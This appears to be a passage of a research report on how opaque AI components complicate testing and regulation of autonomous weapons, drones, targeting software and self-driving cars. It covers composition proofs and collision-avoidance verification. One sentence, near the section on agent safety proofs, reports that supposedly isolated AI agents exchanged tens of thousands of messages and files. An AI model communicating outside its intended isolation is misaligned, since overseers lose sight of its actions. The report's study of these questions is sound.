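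This approach could let a reviewer approve the armed aircraft for the airfield and refuse it for farmland. However, it depends on a way to measure trustworthiness, and Boothby can point only to work in progress. Trustworthiness is harder to measure in linked systems, because high scores for the detector, tracker and planner would not guarantee a high score for the aircraft.

### Arguments against a new ban

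International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes. Opponents of new rules can therefore argue that a weapon whose effects nobody can limit is already unlawful, and that a further ban would mostly affect weapons with lawful uses. This is a good argument about what the law says, but it is weaker on enforcement. In 2023, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on how its autonomy policy applied to any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Outsiders therefore have little evidence about whether weapon reviews stop unsafe weapons. Marijan also expects testing standards to vary between states because their technical abilities differ.

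Another argument is that people also make deadly mistakes. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives two examples in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the second accident.

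Boothby accepts that any fair comparison must include human error, but he thinks people can identify, understand and learn from a person's mistakes, which may be impossible with an AI system. Kovite's examples of people who sincerely give false reasons for their choices weaken this argument. The helicopter case gives it some support, because investigators could discover the mistake without knowing what anyone was thinking. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague on the same plane, who was in contact with the fighters, did not know.

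Cummings wants to replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". A senior decision-maker would certify that a target was legitimate. Manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove through rigorous tests that the weapon could identify its target and respond to changing events better than people could in similar circumstances. Her standard concerns performance, so a weapon could meet it without anyone explaining its inner workings. If a weapon proved better than people, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it.

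The Tomahawk cruise missile meets her standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, and it finds them without machine learning. In 2019, she thought that weapons relying on learned vision were far from meeting it. She showed that a network could fail to recognise common vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus lying on its side, and said that engineers did not know how to test such networks for possible errors. Vision networks have improved since then, but her standard still requires a convincing test. Until engineers have one, strict certification would keep the same opaque weapons out of service as a ban would, but it would allow a weapon into service as soon as it passed, without a change in the law.

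### The American directive

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports. The weapons must also perform well and reliably under realistic conditions, according to a summary in Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the directive did not prohibit developing any particular weapon system. A combination of opaque components could therefore qualify if it met the requirements.

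In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator had always been "in the loop" under the directive. This is misleading if it means that a person approves every attack, because the directive also covers fully autonomous weapons, and a commander can exercise judgment before launching one.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The department does not appear to have published the update, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the update should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, alongside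 the drone or missile that delivers the force. A legal reviewer would then have a clear reason to examine the combination.

American policy on weapons that defend against drones now puts more emphasis on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on these weapons in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than ten days, starting when the reviewer has the required information. Officials must also use earlier component clearances and test results to speed up approvals. Reusing clearances could cause problems with opaque components, since a detector that worked well with one tracker may work badly with another.

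### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

In September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on a final report that contained elements for a possible instrument but left the instrument's legal status open. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on states to use these elements to negotiate a protocol within a year. The protocol would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

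The convention's review conference ran from 16 November until early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding instrument. Instead, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those that objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

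InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider talks outside the convention. Governments held such talks in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. The resulting treaty has more than 160 members, but the United States, Russia and Israel have never joined it.

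## How opaque are the systems now in use and on order?

A ban on opaque combinations would change little if armed forces hardly used them. In 2024 Wood believed that most military systems were simple enough to follow. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), supports his view for that period. Boulanin and Verbruggen catalogued 381 military systems with autonomous functions. They found that targeting software mostly compared sensor readings with stored descriptions of known targets, such as tanks and radars, and that developers were still using machine learning mainly in experiments.

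Boulanin and Verbruggen worked from public sources and sorted systems by function, such as movement or finding targets. Newer lists have similar limits. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that the Department of Defense had at least 685 AI projects, some for weapons. Automated Decision Research, which works for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, keeps an online database of weapons with autonomous functions. A count of projects or weapons does not show which components are learned or who may inspect them, so finding out means going through the systems one at a time.

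### Uncrewed fighters with exchangeable software

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and carry extra sensors and weapons. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. It expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

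The Air Force is buying the mission software separately. This software does much of a pilot's work, such as choosing a route and carrying out tactics, while the aircraft's own flight controls keep it stable and move its control surfaces. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that can supply the software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI have contracts for the first of two six-month contests, after which the Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It can still license software from any of the six companies during the six-year contract.

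The exchange works through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for connecting mission software to an aircraft. In February 2026, Collins' program Sidekick was flying on General Atomics' prototype aircraft and Shield AI's Hivemind on Anduril's, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes. General Atomics connected Sidekick to its own flight control system, according to its *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). Knowledge of the aircraft is therefore divided much as it is on the search aircraft, with Collins knowing how Sidekick chooses a manoeuvre and General Atomics knowing how the aircraft carries it out.

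It is harder to find out which parts are learned. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* calls Sidekick and Hivemind artificial intelligence, but that term covers written rules and route-searching programs as well as neural networks. The Air Force did not mention neural networks when it announced the February flights or the June contracts. Shield AI writes in *Autonomy for the World* that it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate" on a different aircraft, the X-62A test jet. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score. Shield AI has experience building learned pilots, but this does not show how much of the CCA version is learned.

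A-GRA could help testers even if the mission software is opaque. Suppose the software sends the aircraft a command to turn to a heading of 270 degrees and climb to 9,000 metres. If such commands cross a standard interface, a test team could record them and compare those from all six companies' programs in the same simulated encounter. The team would see the commands but not how each program produced them. It might also be unable to observe the interfaces inside the mission software, such as the one between a tracker and a planner, because a standard for connecting software to aircraft does not have to cover them.

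The parts that engineers understand can also fail. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42, the prototype of the FQ-42, crashed because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft business, explains that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but this one was new, built for hard manoeuvres, and had flown only about 43 times. Trimble describes it as a non-linear inversion autopilot. Autopilots of this type use equations for the aircraft's motion to work out which control movements will produce the required turn or climb, so a wrong weight leads to wrong movements. The company found and corrected the error, and test flights resumed after 21 May. With a purely learned controller, the company might not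 have been able to trace the crash to one wrong quantity and correct it.

### Secrecy and overnight updates

The Air Force has withheld some facts about the CCA programme, a kind of opacity unrelated to neural networks. It originally gave autonomy contracts to five companies, and officials declined to name them all. It also did not disclose the value of the June contracts or how many aircraft each maker would build, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

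The October flights followed the same pattern. An F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, the prototype of Anduril's aircraft, from the air, but the Air Force gave no details of the autonomy software (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November, Shield AI announced that Hivemind had carried out the pilot's directives (Defense Daily, *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*). Hivemind also flew several CCAs in formation on 26 October and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, but Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part or which types they were (UA.News, *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*). Outsiders therefore learned from the company that sells the software which program was flying the aircraft. Government testers presumably know far more, though the public cannot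 tell how much.

Even those testers could fall behind if the software is updated often. Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Daily updates to one program on two types of aircraft could produce up to 730 new combinations of software and aircraft a year. A team that needed two weeks to examine one version might finish after 14 newer ones had flown.

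The armed forces used to upgrade large programs every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI updates within hours or days. He thinks updates should continue during a war because the enemy will adapt and old software will go stale, so he suggests training people in front-line units to test the updates themselves. They could repeat a fixed set of trials overnight, but they would have little time to look inside a changed network.

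### Targeting software and Agent Network

Some military AI proposes targets or gathers information about them, and people decide whether to attack. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 by using computer vision to find objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, runs on software from the data company Palantir and combines information from many sources for commanders.

Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a congressional committee that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury. The number is evidence that the armed forces use the system widely, but it is little help in judging how opaque the system is. A learned detector may have found most of those targets, or people may have found them and used Maven to organise the information. The detector's errors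 would matter far more in the first case.

Sullivan's Lieber Institute article calling for explainable targeting reports that Israeli officials credited their targeting system Habsora, or "the Gospel", with raising the number of sites they could target in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. Sullivan expects armed forces to keep the workings of such systems highly classified, and he considers this appropriate. Test teams with security clearance could still be allowed to examine a classified system, but a supplier's trade secrets may keep out the government's own testers even when nothing is classified.

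Agent Network has more layers of suppliers. The Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since 2025), in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names Palantir as the provider of the command software on which the network builds and Lumbra as the provider of software that coordinates agents. The department says that leading AI companies are taking part but does not name them. It also says that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders make every decision.

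Richard and colleagues divide systems of this kind into a model, an agent and a deployed system, and opacity differs between the three:

- The model is the large neural network that interprets text and chooses actions. Richard and colleagues say that even the developers of the most advanced models cannot interpret their internal mechanisms. A contract that gave testers every parameter would not change this.
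- Much of what turns the model into an agent is ordinary code, which a tester with permission could read. A tester could also record which sources the agent consulted and what it stored.
- The deployed system joins several agents to one another and to their operators. A tester could read messages between agents if they are in ordinary language. But an agent's message may give a reason that did not actually lead to its choice.

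Too little information is public to show whether Wood was right about most military AI in 2024. His description does not fit Agent Network, which depends on models whose workings even their makers cannot follow. It may or may not fit the CCA, depending on how much of the mission software is learned.

### Self-driving cars with and without modules

Developers of self-driving cars have publicly disagreed about whether to build a system from separate parts. In a modular design, one program detects the objects around the car, another tracks them over time, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses a path. Autoware, an open-source set of driving software, works this way. Its laser-based detector is a neural network, while its planning has relied largely on written rules. Anyone can read the code and record the messages that pass between modules.

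In an end-to-end design, engineers train one network to go from sensor readings to driving decisions. In 2016, Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia described an influential example in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Their network had about 250,000 parameters and turned images from a camera at the front of the car into steering commands. They trained it on about 72 hours of human driving without labelling the edges of the road, but when they displayed its internal activity, they saw that it had learned to respond to those edges.

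In early 2024, Tesla said in the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. Outsiders can drive the car and watch what it does, but they cannot inspect the network to check this claim.

End-to-end training can improve driving because hand-designed interfaces throw information away. On the search aircraft, the tracker drops the half-hidden car when its score falls from 0.62 to 0.58, so the planner receives no sign of it. A single network could keep that weak evidence and have the aircraft look again. End-to-end training also counts an error only if it makes the driving worse, whereas engineers who train a detector separately may penalise a one-metre error equally for a car in the next lane and a car parked far from the road.

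Opacity makes failures harder to diagnose. Suppose a modular car fails to brake in time for a pedestrian in 10 of 1,000 simulated encounters. The recordings might show that the detector missed the pedestrian seven times, the tracker lost the pedestrian twice and the planner braked too late once. The test team would know to examine the detector first. If an end-to-end car failed in the same 10 encounters, the team would have records of the images and the braking, but not of what went wrong in between. The team could still search the network's internal activity, but that takes much longer and may not give a clear answer.

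Some designs combine parts of both approaches. Yihan Hu and colleagues' *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes UniAD, a network with separate sections for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, all trained together. Each section produces results that a person can read, such as the positions of other cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a similar design for its own software in December 2025. Its components exchange learned codes, which lets engineers train them together, and also produce a readable description of objects and roads that the company uses for safety checks.

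Outputs that people can read help testers only if the driving depends on them. In UniAD, the modules pass lists of learned numbers to one another and also produce positions on a map. The planner works from the numbers, so it might fail to respond to a cyclist that the map shows correctly. A tester can alter the numbers that represent the cyclist and check whether the planned path changes. If only the map changes, the map is a poor guide to what the planner will do.

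The same choice applies to military aircraft. A-GRA keeps an interface between the mission software and the aircraft, but a company could still replace all of its mission software with one large network. The Air Force could then exchange that software as easily as before, but its testers would have fewer places to look inside it.

### What a purchaser could remove

A government or company buying a system can remove some obstacles with money or better contract terms. Others come from the type of component, and for now the buyer can avoid them only by buying something else.

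| What keeps testers out | What a purchaser could require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Access to code, parameters and training records | The network may still be hard to interpret |
| Classification | Security clearance for an independent test team | The public cannot check the team's findings |
| Rapid replacement | A copy of every version, notice of changes and time to test them | Improvements arrive later |
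| Few internal interfaces | A modular design, or readable results from inside the network | Performance may fall, and the network may not rely on those results |
| Parameters with no clear meaning | A simpler component | The simpler component may not be able to do the task |

In principle, trade secrets are the easiest obstacle to remove. Under American defence procurement rules, the government normally gets broad rights to software it paid to develop but much narrower rights to software a company developed with its own money. It can negotiate for broader rights, though Porter and colleagues found in 2020 that suppliers resisted. The contract would have to name parameters and training data, because the code that runs a neural network can be short and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

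Purchasers could inspect some material without taking copies. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in their lane, lets a manufacturer retain confidential design material if it allows the approval authority to inspect it. A defence buyer could ask for a similar arrangement, in which testers examine a network on the supplier's premises and take away only their findings. This would protect the supplier's work from being copied, but testers would depend on the supplier's equipment and schedule, which would be awkward if the software changed every night.

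The Air Force is in a strong position to ask for access to the CCA software before it chooses a primary supplier in 2027. Three companies are competing for that role, and A-GRA makes it cheaper to replace one that refuses. The Air Force has announced that suppliers must keep complying with A-GRA and that the full licence fee depends on operators' feedback and combat performance. The announcement did not mention access for testers, although the contracts may provide for it. Paying by results gives a company a reason to make software that works well in the missions operators fly, but much less reason to reveal how it might behave in other missions.

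The Air Force could also limit the effects of rapid replacement without banning overnight updates. Suppliers could make small changes under standing approval, such as adding a new radar signal to a list, but wait for further tests before releasing a retrained network. It is hard to decide which changes are small. An engineer can usually trace where a program uses a new list entry, but one round of retraining may alter every parameter.

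### What a public record would settle

A useful public record would describe components as well as complete systems. For each component, it would need to include:

- the supplier and the date of the version in use
- whether the component uses written rules, a neural network or both
- whether testers could inspect its code, parameters, training data and internal activity
- which interfaces testers could record
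- what had changed since the last full test

With such a record, people could count opaque systems instead of arguing from examples. Suppose it covered 50 military systems, of which 30 had no learned components and 20 did. Wood's description would still fit most of the systems. If suppliers had let testers inspect the parameters of only five of the 20, nobody could yet say how much of the opacity in the other 15 was technical, and the obvious first step would be better contracts that gave testers access.

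Besides counting systems, the record would have to show roughly how often forces used each one and for what, because one widely used system can matter more than many rarely used ones. An entry for Maven, for example, could give the share of targets that a learned detector proposed first.

Armed forces have good reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy who knew which detector a drone used could practise deceiving it. They could publish totals for each class of system and give the details to an independent reviewer with security clearance. American civilian agencies already publish lists of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense is exempt.

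## Do results for separate components hold once they are joined?

Suppose tests show that the search aircraft's detector, tracker and planner each succeed in 99% of cases, and the aircraft succeeds only when all three do. The aircraft's success rate must then be between 97% and 99%. It is lowest when no two components fail in the same case, because their failures add up to 3%, and highest when all three always fail together. If the failures are independent, the rate is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or just over 97%. The range is narrow enough to be useful even if the team doesn't know how the failures are related.

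The same reasoning works for any number of components. If they fail with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

largest p ≤ probability that the system fails ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

With ten components at 99% each, the system succeeds in 90% to 99% of cases, provided each component still receives the kind of inputs on which testers measured its 99%. In a joined system, those inputs come from the other components, so component tests alone may not establish how often the system succeeds.

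### A better detector and a worse aircraft

In an invented example, the detector company tests two versions of its network on 100 photographs of half-hidden cars. It counts a car as found if the network scores it at least 0.30. The old version finds 90 cars, with scores between 0.62 and 0.70. The new version finds 96, but with scores between 0.52 and 0.58. The company reports an improvement because the new version found more cars.

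But the tracker still requires a score of 0.60 to start a new track. It could start tracks for 90 of the half-hidden cars with the old detector but starts none with the new one, so the planner receives no sign of them. The tracker still follows its rules exactly, but its success rate came from trials with the old detector's scores and no longer applies.

A contract could prevent this mistake by fixing what a score means, for example by requiring that 60% of the objects with a score of 0.60 are vehicles. Such a contract is harder to write for the 64-number code that describes each vehicle's appearance, because nobody can write down what each number should mean. Suppose the tracker company used trials with the old detector to choose how different two codes can be before the tracker treats them as two vehicles. Retraining the detector might make that limit too strict or too loose.

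A change to one component can also affect other components in the loop. If the planner company releases a version that flies further from roads, cars look smaller in the photographs and the detector misses more of them, even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, point out that a later component can damp or amplify the instability of an earlier one. They offer a method of analysis and an invented air-traffic example, but no data. The search aircraft's tracker can both damp and amplify instability in the detector's scores. Once the tracker has confirmed a car, a score that flickers between 0.58 and 0.62 does no harm, but before confirmation the same flicker makes the tracker drop the car. A tester who knew only how much the detector's scores varied could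 not tell whether the variation mattered.

### Counting the combinations

Testing the components together in every combination of modes would take the team too long on a larger aircraft. If the aircraft has six components, each with ten modes, such as a camera's night setting or a planner's return-home mode, it has a million joint states. At half an hour per flight, trying each one once would take 57 years of continuous flying.

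Testing every pair of modes takes far fewer flights. Six components form 15 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations of modes, which makes 1,500 pairs of modes. A single flight puts every component in one mode and so covers 15 of them. The team therefore needs at least 100 flights, and probably somewhat more, because some flights are likely to repeat pairs that others already cover.

Testing pairs of conditions is a sensible place to start. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 70% to 97% of the failures, depending on the software. The rest needed three to six conditions at once, so a team that tested only pairs could miss them.

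This evidence comes from conventional programs, whose settings engineers can list, but nobody can list a learned detector's modes in the same way. Its results may depend on the angle of the sun, the colour of a car and the density of the leaves above it, all of which vary continuously. The team can divide the sun's angle into ten bands, but the detector's behaviour may change within a band. The order of events also matters in a closed loop, because a flight that enters haze and then turns may end differently from one that turns first.

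### Why backups disappoint

When an aircraft needs every component to work, fewer flights go wrong if the components fail in the same cases. Engineers often add a second component in case the first one fails. It is then better for the two to fail in different cases, because the backup is useful only when the main component has failed.

Suppose the team adds a second detector from another company, and each detector misses 1% of vehicles. If the misses are unrelated, both detectors miss the same vehicle in 0.01% of cases. But some photographs are harder than others. Let 10% of the photographs be hazy, and let each detector miss 8.2% of vehicles in haze and 0.2% in clear air. Each still misses 1% overall. Even if their misses are unrelated within each kind of weather, the chance that both miss a vehicle is:

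0.10 × 0.082² + 0.90 × 0.002² = 0.068%

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that a backup component gives less protection when inputs differ more in difficulty. Let q be the chance that a component fails on a particular input. Two components built independently to the same specification then fail together with a probability equal to the square of the average q plus the variance of q. Multiplying their average failure rates gives only the first term, so it underestimates joint failures whenever some inputs are harder than others.

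In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple system that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as if their failures had been unrelated. In a few cases, eight programs failed at once.

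The experiment shows that a team cannot simply multiply the failure rates of components that different people built to estimate how often they will fail together. Backups may still be useful, since two programs rarely failed together. The programmers were students who worked from one specification, and professional companies might do better. But companies that build learned detectors might do worse, because they often train similar networks on the same public photographs. The test team can find out by running both detectors on the same difficult images and counting the vehicles that both miss.

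### Two proofs about safe parts

Arithmetic about failure rates does not settle whether some other test of the parts could guarantee that the whole is safe. Two 2026 preprints on software agents prove that certain kinds of guarantee are impossible, using examples small enough to check by hand.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes each agent by its capabilities, meaning the things it can do. Rules say which capabilities together unlock a new one. The closure of a set of capabilities is what an agent ends up with after applying every rule until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule:

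u₁ and u₂ together unlock f, which is forbidden

An agent with only u₁ can unlock nothing, so it is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂. If the two work together, they have both capabilities and can reach f. For example, one agent in a hospital might be able to read patients' records and another to send messages to outsiders. Together they could leak a record, which neither could do alone.

The danger arises because the rule requires a combination of capabilities. If every rule needed only one capability, joining two safe agents would always give a safe pair, because one of them could already reach anything the pair could reach. A diagram with an arrow from each capability to whatever it unlocks cannot show this danger without a special symbol for the combination.

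Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and a provisional patent covers the methods in the paper. The proof assumes that an agent never loses a capability and that someone has already written down the rules. With a complete list of rules, a computer can quickly work out what a whole group of agents could reach, so the proof is a reason to check the group rather than give up. Getting a complete list is much harder, because few people would think to write down a rule that connects muddy tracks, a dry field and a tank.

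To see how common such rules are, Spera analysed 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps can be harmless. In an invented example from the paper, a travel assistant needs a customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can work out the best price. The 42.6% therefore measures how common the structure behind the proof is, not how often safe agents become dangerous together. An automatic rule also supplied some of the labels, and the planned checks on two other collections were unfinished.

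*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a related result for agents that exchange messages. A small version of their argument uses four agents. Sender 1 always sends the number 1, and sender 2 always sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 does so if it gets a 2. Every agent is safe by itself, because the senders run nothing and the receivers get no messages. A sender and a receiver are dangerous together only when their numbers match.

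Suppose a certifier wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both must be on it. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also safe together, so they must be on it too. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are then both on the list even though they are dangerous together, so no such list can exist.

The certifier could refuse to approve either receiver, because each would do something dangerous if it got the wrong message. Every approved pair would then be safe, but the certifier would also reject some harmless pairs, so it would not approve exactly the safe ones. A contract avoids this problem by stating that sender 1 sends only 1 and that receiver 2 is safe as long as it never gets a 2. Researchers used this kind of assume-guarantee reasoning for the aircraft on the taxiway. The proof rules out a simple pass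 or fail for each agent, but not conditional certificates that someone compares before joining the agents.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that someone can check the complete group if every agent has limited memory and there is a definite way to recognise dangerous programs. A group with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so the checker can run it until that happens. The number of states makes this difficult. Even if each agent had only 16 states, far fewer than real agents have, two agents would have up to 256 joint states and six would have up to nearly 17 million.

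Both results show that safe parts do not always make a safe whole, but neither shows that most combinations are dangerous. Franco and Gershenson say explicitly that they do not claim safe agents are impossible to build. The results also leave out much of what matters for an aircraft, such as wind, timing and the probability of each failure. They are a closer fit for the agents that Richard and colleagues studied, which pass one another messages that nobody specified in advance. Even the assumption that an agent is alone may be wrong. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

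### Driving on recordings and driving for real

The proofs show what can happen, and research on self-driving cars gives some idea of what usually happens. Developers often test driving software in open loop, which means they play it recordings of human driving and compare its choices with the driver's. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a real or simulated car.

Suppose one program always steers the car half a degree too far left, and another errs by half a degree left and right in turn. When tested on a recording, their errors have the same average size, because every new image shows the road from the human driver's position, wherever the program steered. In closed loop, where the program's steering moves the car, the second car stays roughly in its lane. The first drifts nearly 90 centimetres to the left over the next 100 metres, and its camera then shows the road from a position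 that the recordings may not include.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla and colleagues (2018) measured how well many driving networks' errors on recordings predicted their success at reaching destinations in a simulated town. Among the better networks, steering error was only weakly related to success. The best measure they tried had a correlation of 0.65 with success, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. Recordings from a single camera, with no deliberate disturbances to the steering, were the least informative, so part of the problem was the choice of test data.

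Newer tests on recordings do better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares results for eight driving methods on NAVSIM, which uses recordings, and Bench2Drive, which uses closed-loop simulation:

| Measure on recordings | Correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | −0.36, which could easily be chance |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |
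| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM's combined score for safety and progress | 0.90 |

The combined score is a good guide to which method drives better, although it still ranks some methods in the wrong order. The result for collisions is weak because most methods already scored close to the maximum, leaving little difference to measure. The study suggests that small errors may grow into missed traffic signals, blocked roads and journeys that run out of time, but its data cannot confirm this. All of these figures are uncertain because the study covered only eight methods.

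Two surveys give reasons not to rely on even a high correlation alone. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that tests on recordings often penalise a valid choice because the human driver made a different one. If the driver waited behind a parked van, a program that safely passes it loses marks. Other road users in a recording also cannot react to what the program does. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that such tests cannot measure whether a car recovers from its own mistakes.

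These studies compare two ways of testing a complete driving program. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) is closer to the search aircraft, because it tests one component alone and then joined to others. The experiment ran the same modular driving software with each of 16 object detectors on 36 simulated routes. Every measure of the detectors' accuracy on their own correlated highly with how well the car drove. Standard accuracy measures correlated slightly better than those designed around the planner's needs.

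This is the best evidence here that component results carry over, and it makes it hard to defend the strongest opposite claim, that a tester can learn nothing about the whole system from them. But the rest of the software stayed the same throughout. A buyer could use the result to choose between detectors for that car, but not to judge whether the same detector would do best with a different tracker, or whether the car that did best was safe. If three detectors led to nine, six and three crashes, accuracy and crashes could be perfectly correlated even though all three cars were too unsafe for the road.

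### True statements about collision avoidance

For a system that must avoid every accident, a proof about a component would be more useful than a correlation. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how such a proof can be correct and still leave the system unsafe. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks to replace the table. Together they take up less than three megabytes and give nearly the same advice. Once a second, the system chooses which network to use, based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

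*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) used formal verification to check ten properties of the networks, one network at a time. Two properties said that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The tool proved both for all 42 networks to which they applied. Another property failed in 35 networks, though the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. A counterexample to a further property confirmed a fault already seen in simulations, and some checks ran out of time.

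Advising a turn is different from avoiding a collision. That depends on how fast each aircraft is flying, how quickly the aircraft turns, and what the networks advise over the following seconds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together. They gave the system every advantage: perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flew in a straight line. They searched in four steps:

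1. Start with every way in which the two aircraft could be within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.
2. Calculate where they could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks at those positions, rounded to a grid so that there are a limited number to check, and keep only the positions where the networks' advice leads to the near collision.
4. Repeat until no positions are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system has not yet started to act.

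If the search reached that distance, they replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding. They usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one, an aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back, so it would have been safer without the advice.

Another case resembles the problem with the detector's scores. A few seconds before the near collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean directly behind, but as inputs to the network they are as far apart as two angles can be. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. The angle was calculated correctly, and a tester who looked at the network's answer to only one of the two numbers might not have noticed the problem.

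The joined analysis also proved that the system with rounded inputs never allowed a near collision if the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The researchers found another near collision at 964 feet per second, using the original networks. No list of properties for the separate networks had revealed this speed boundary.

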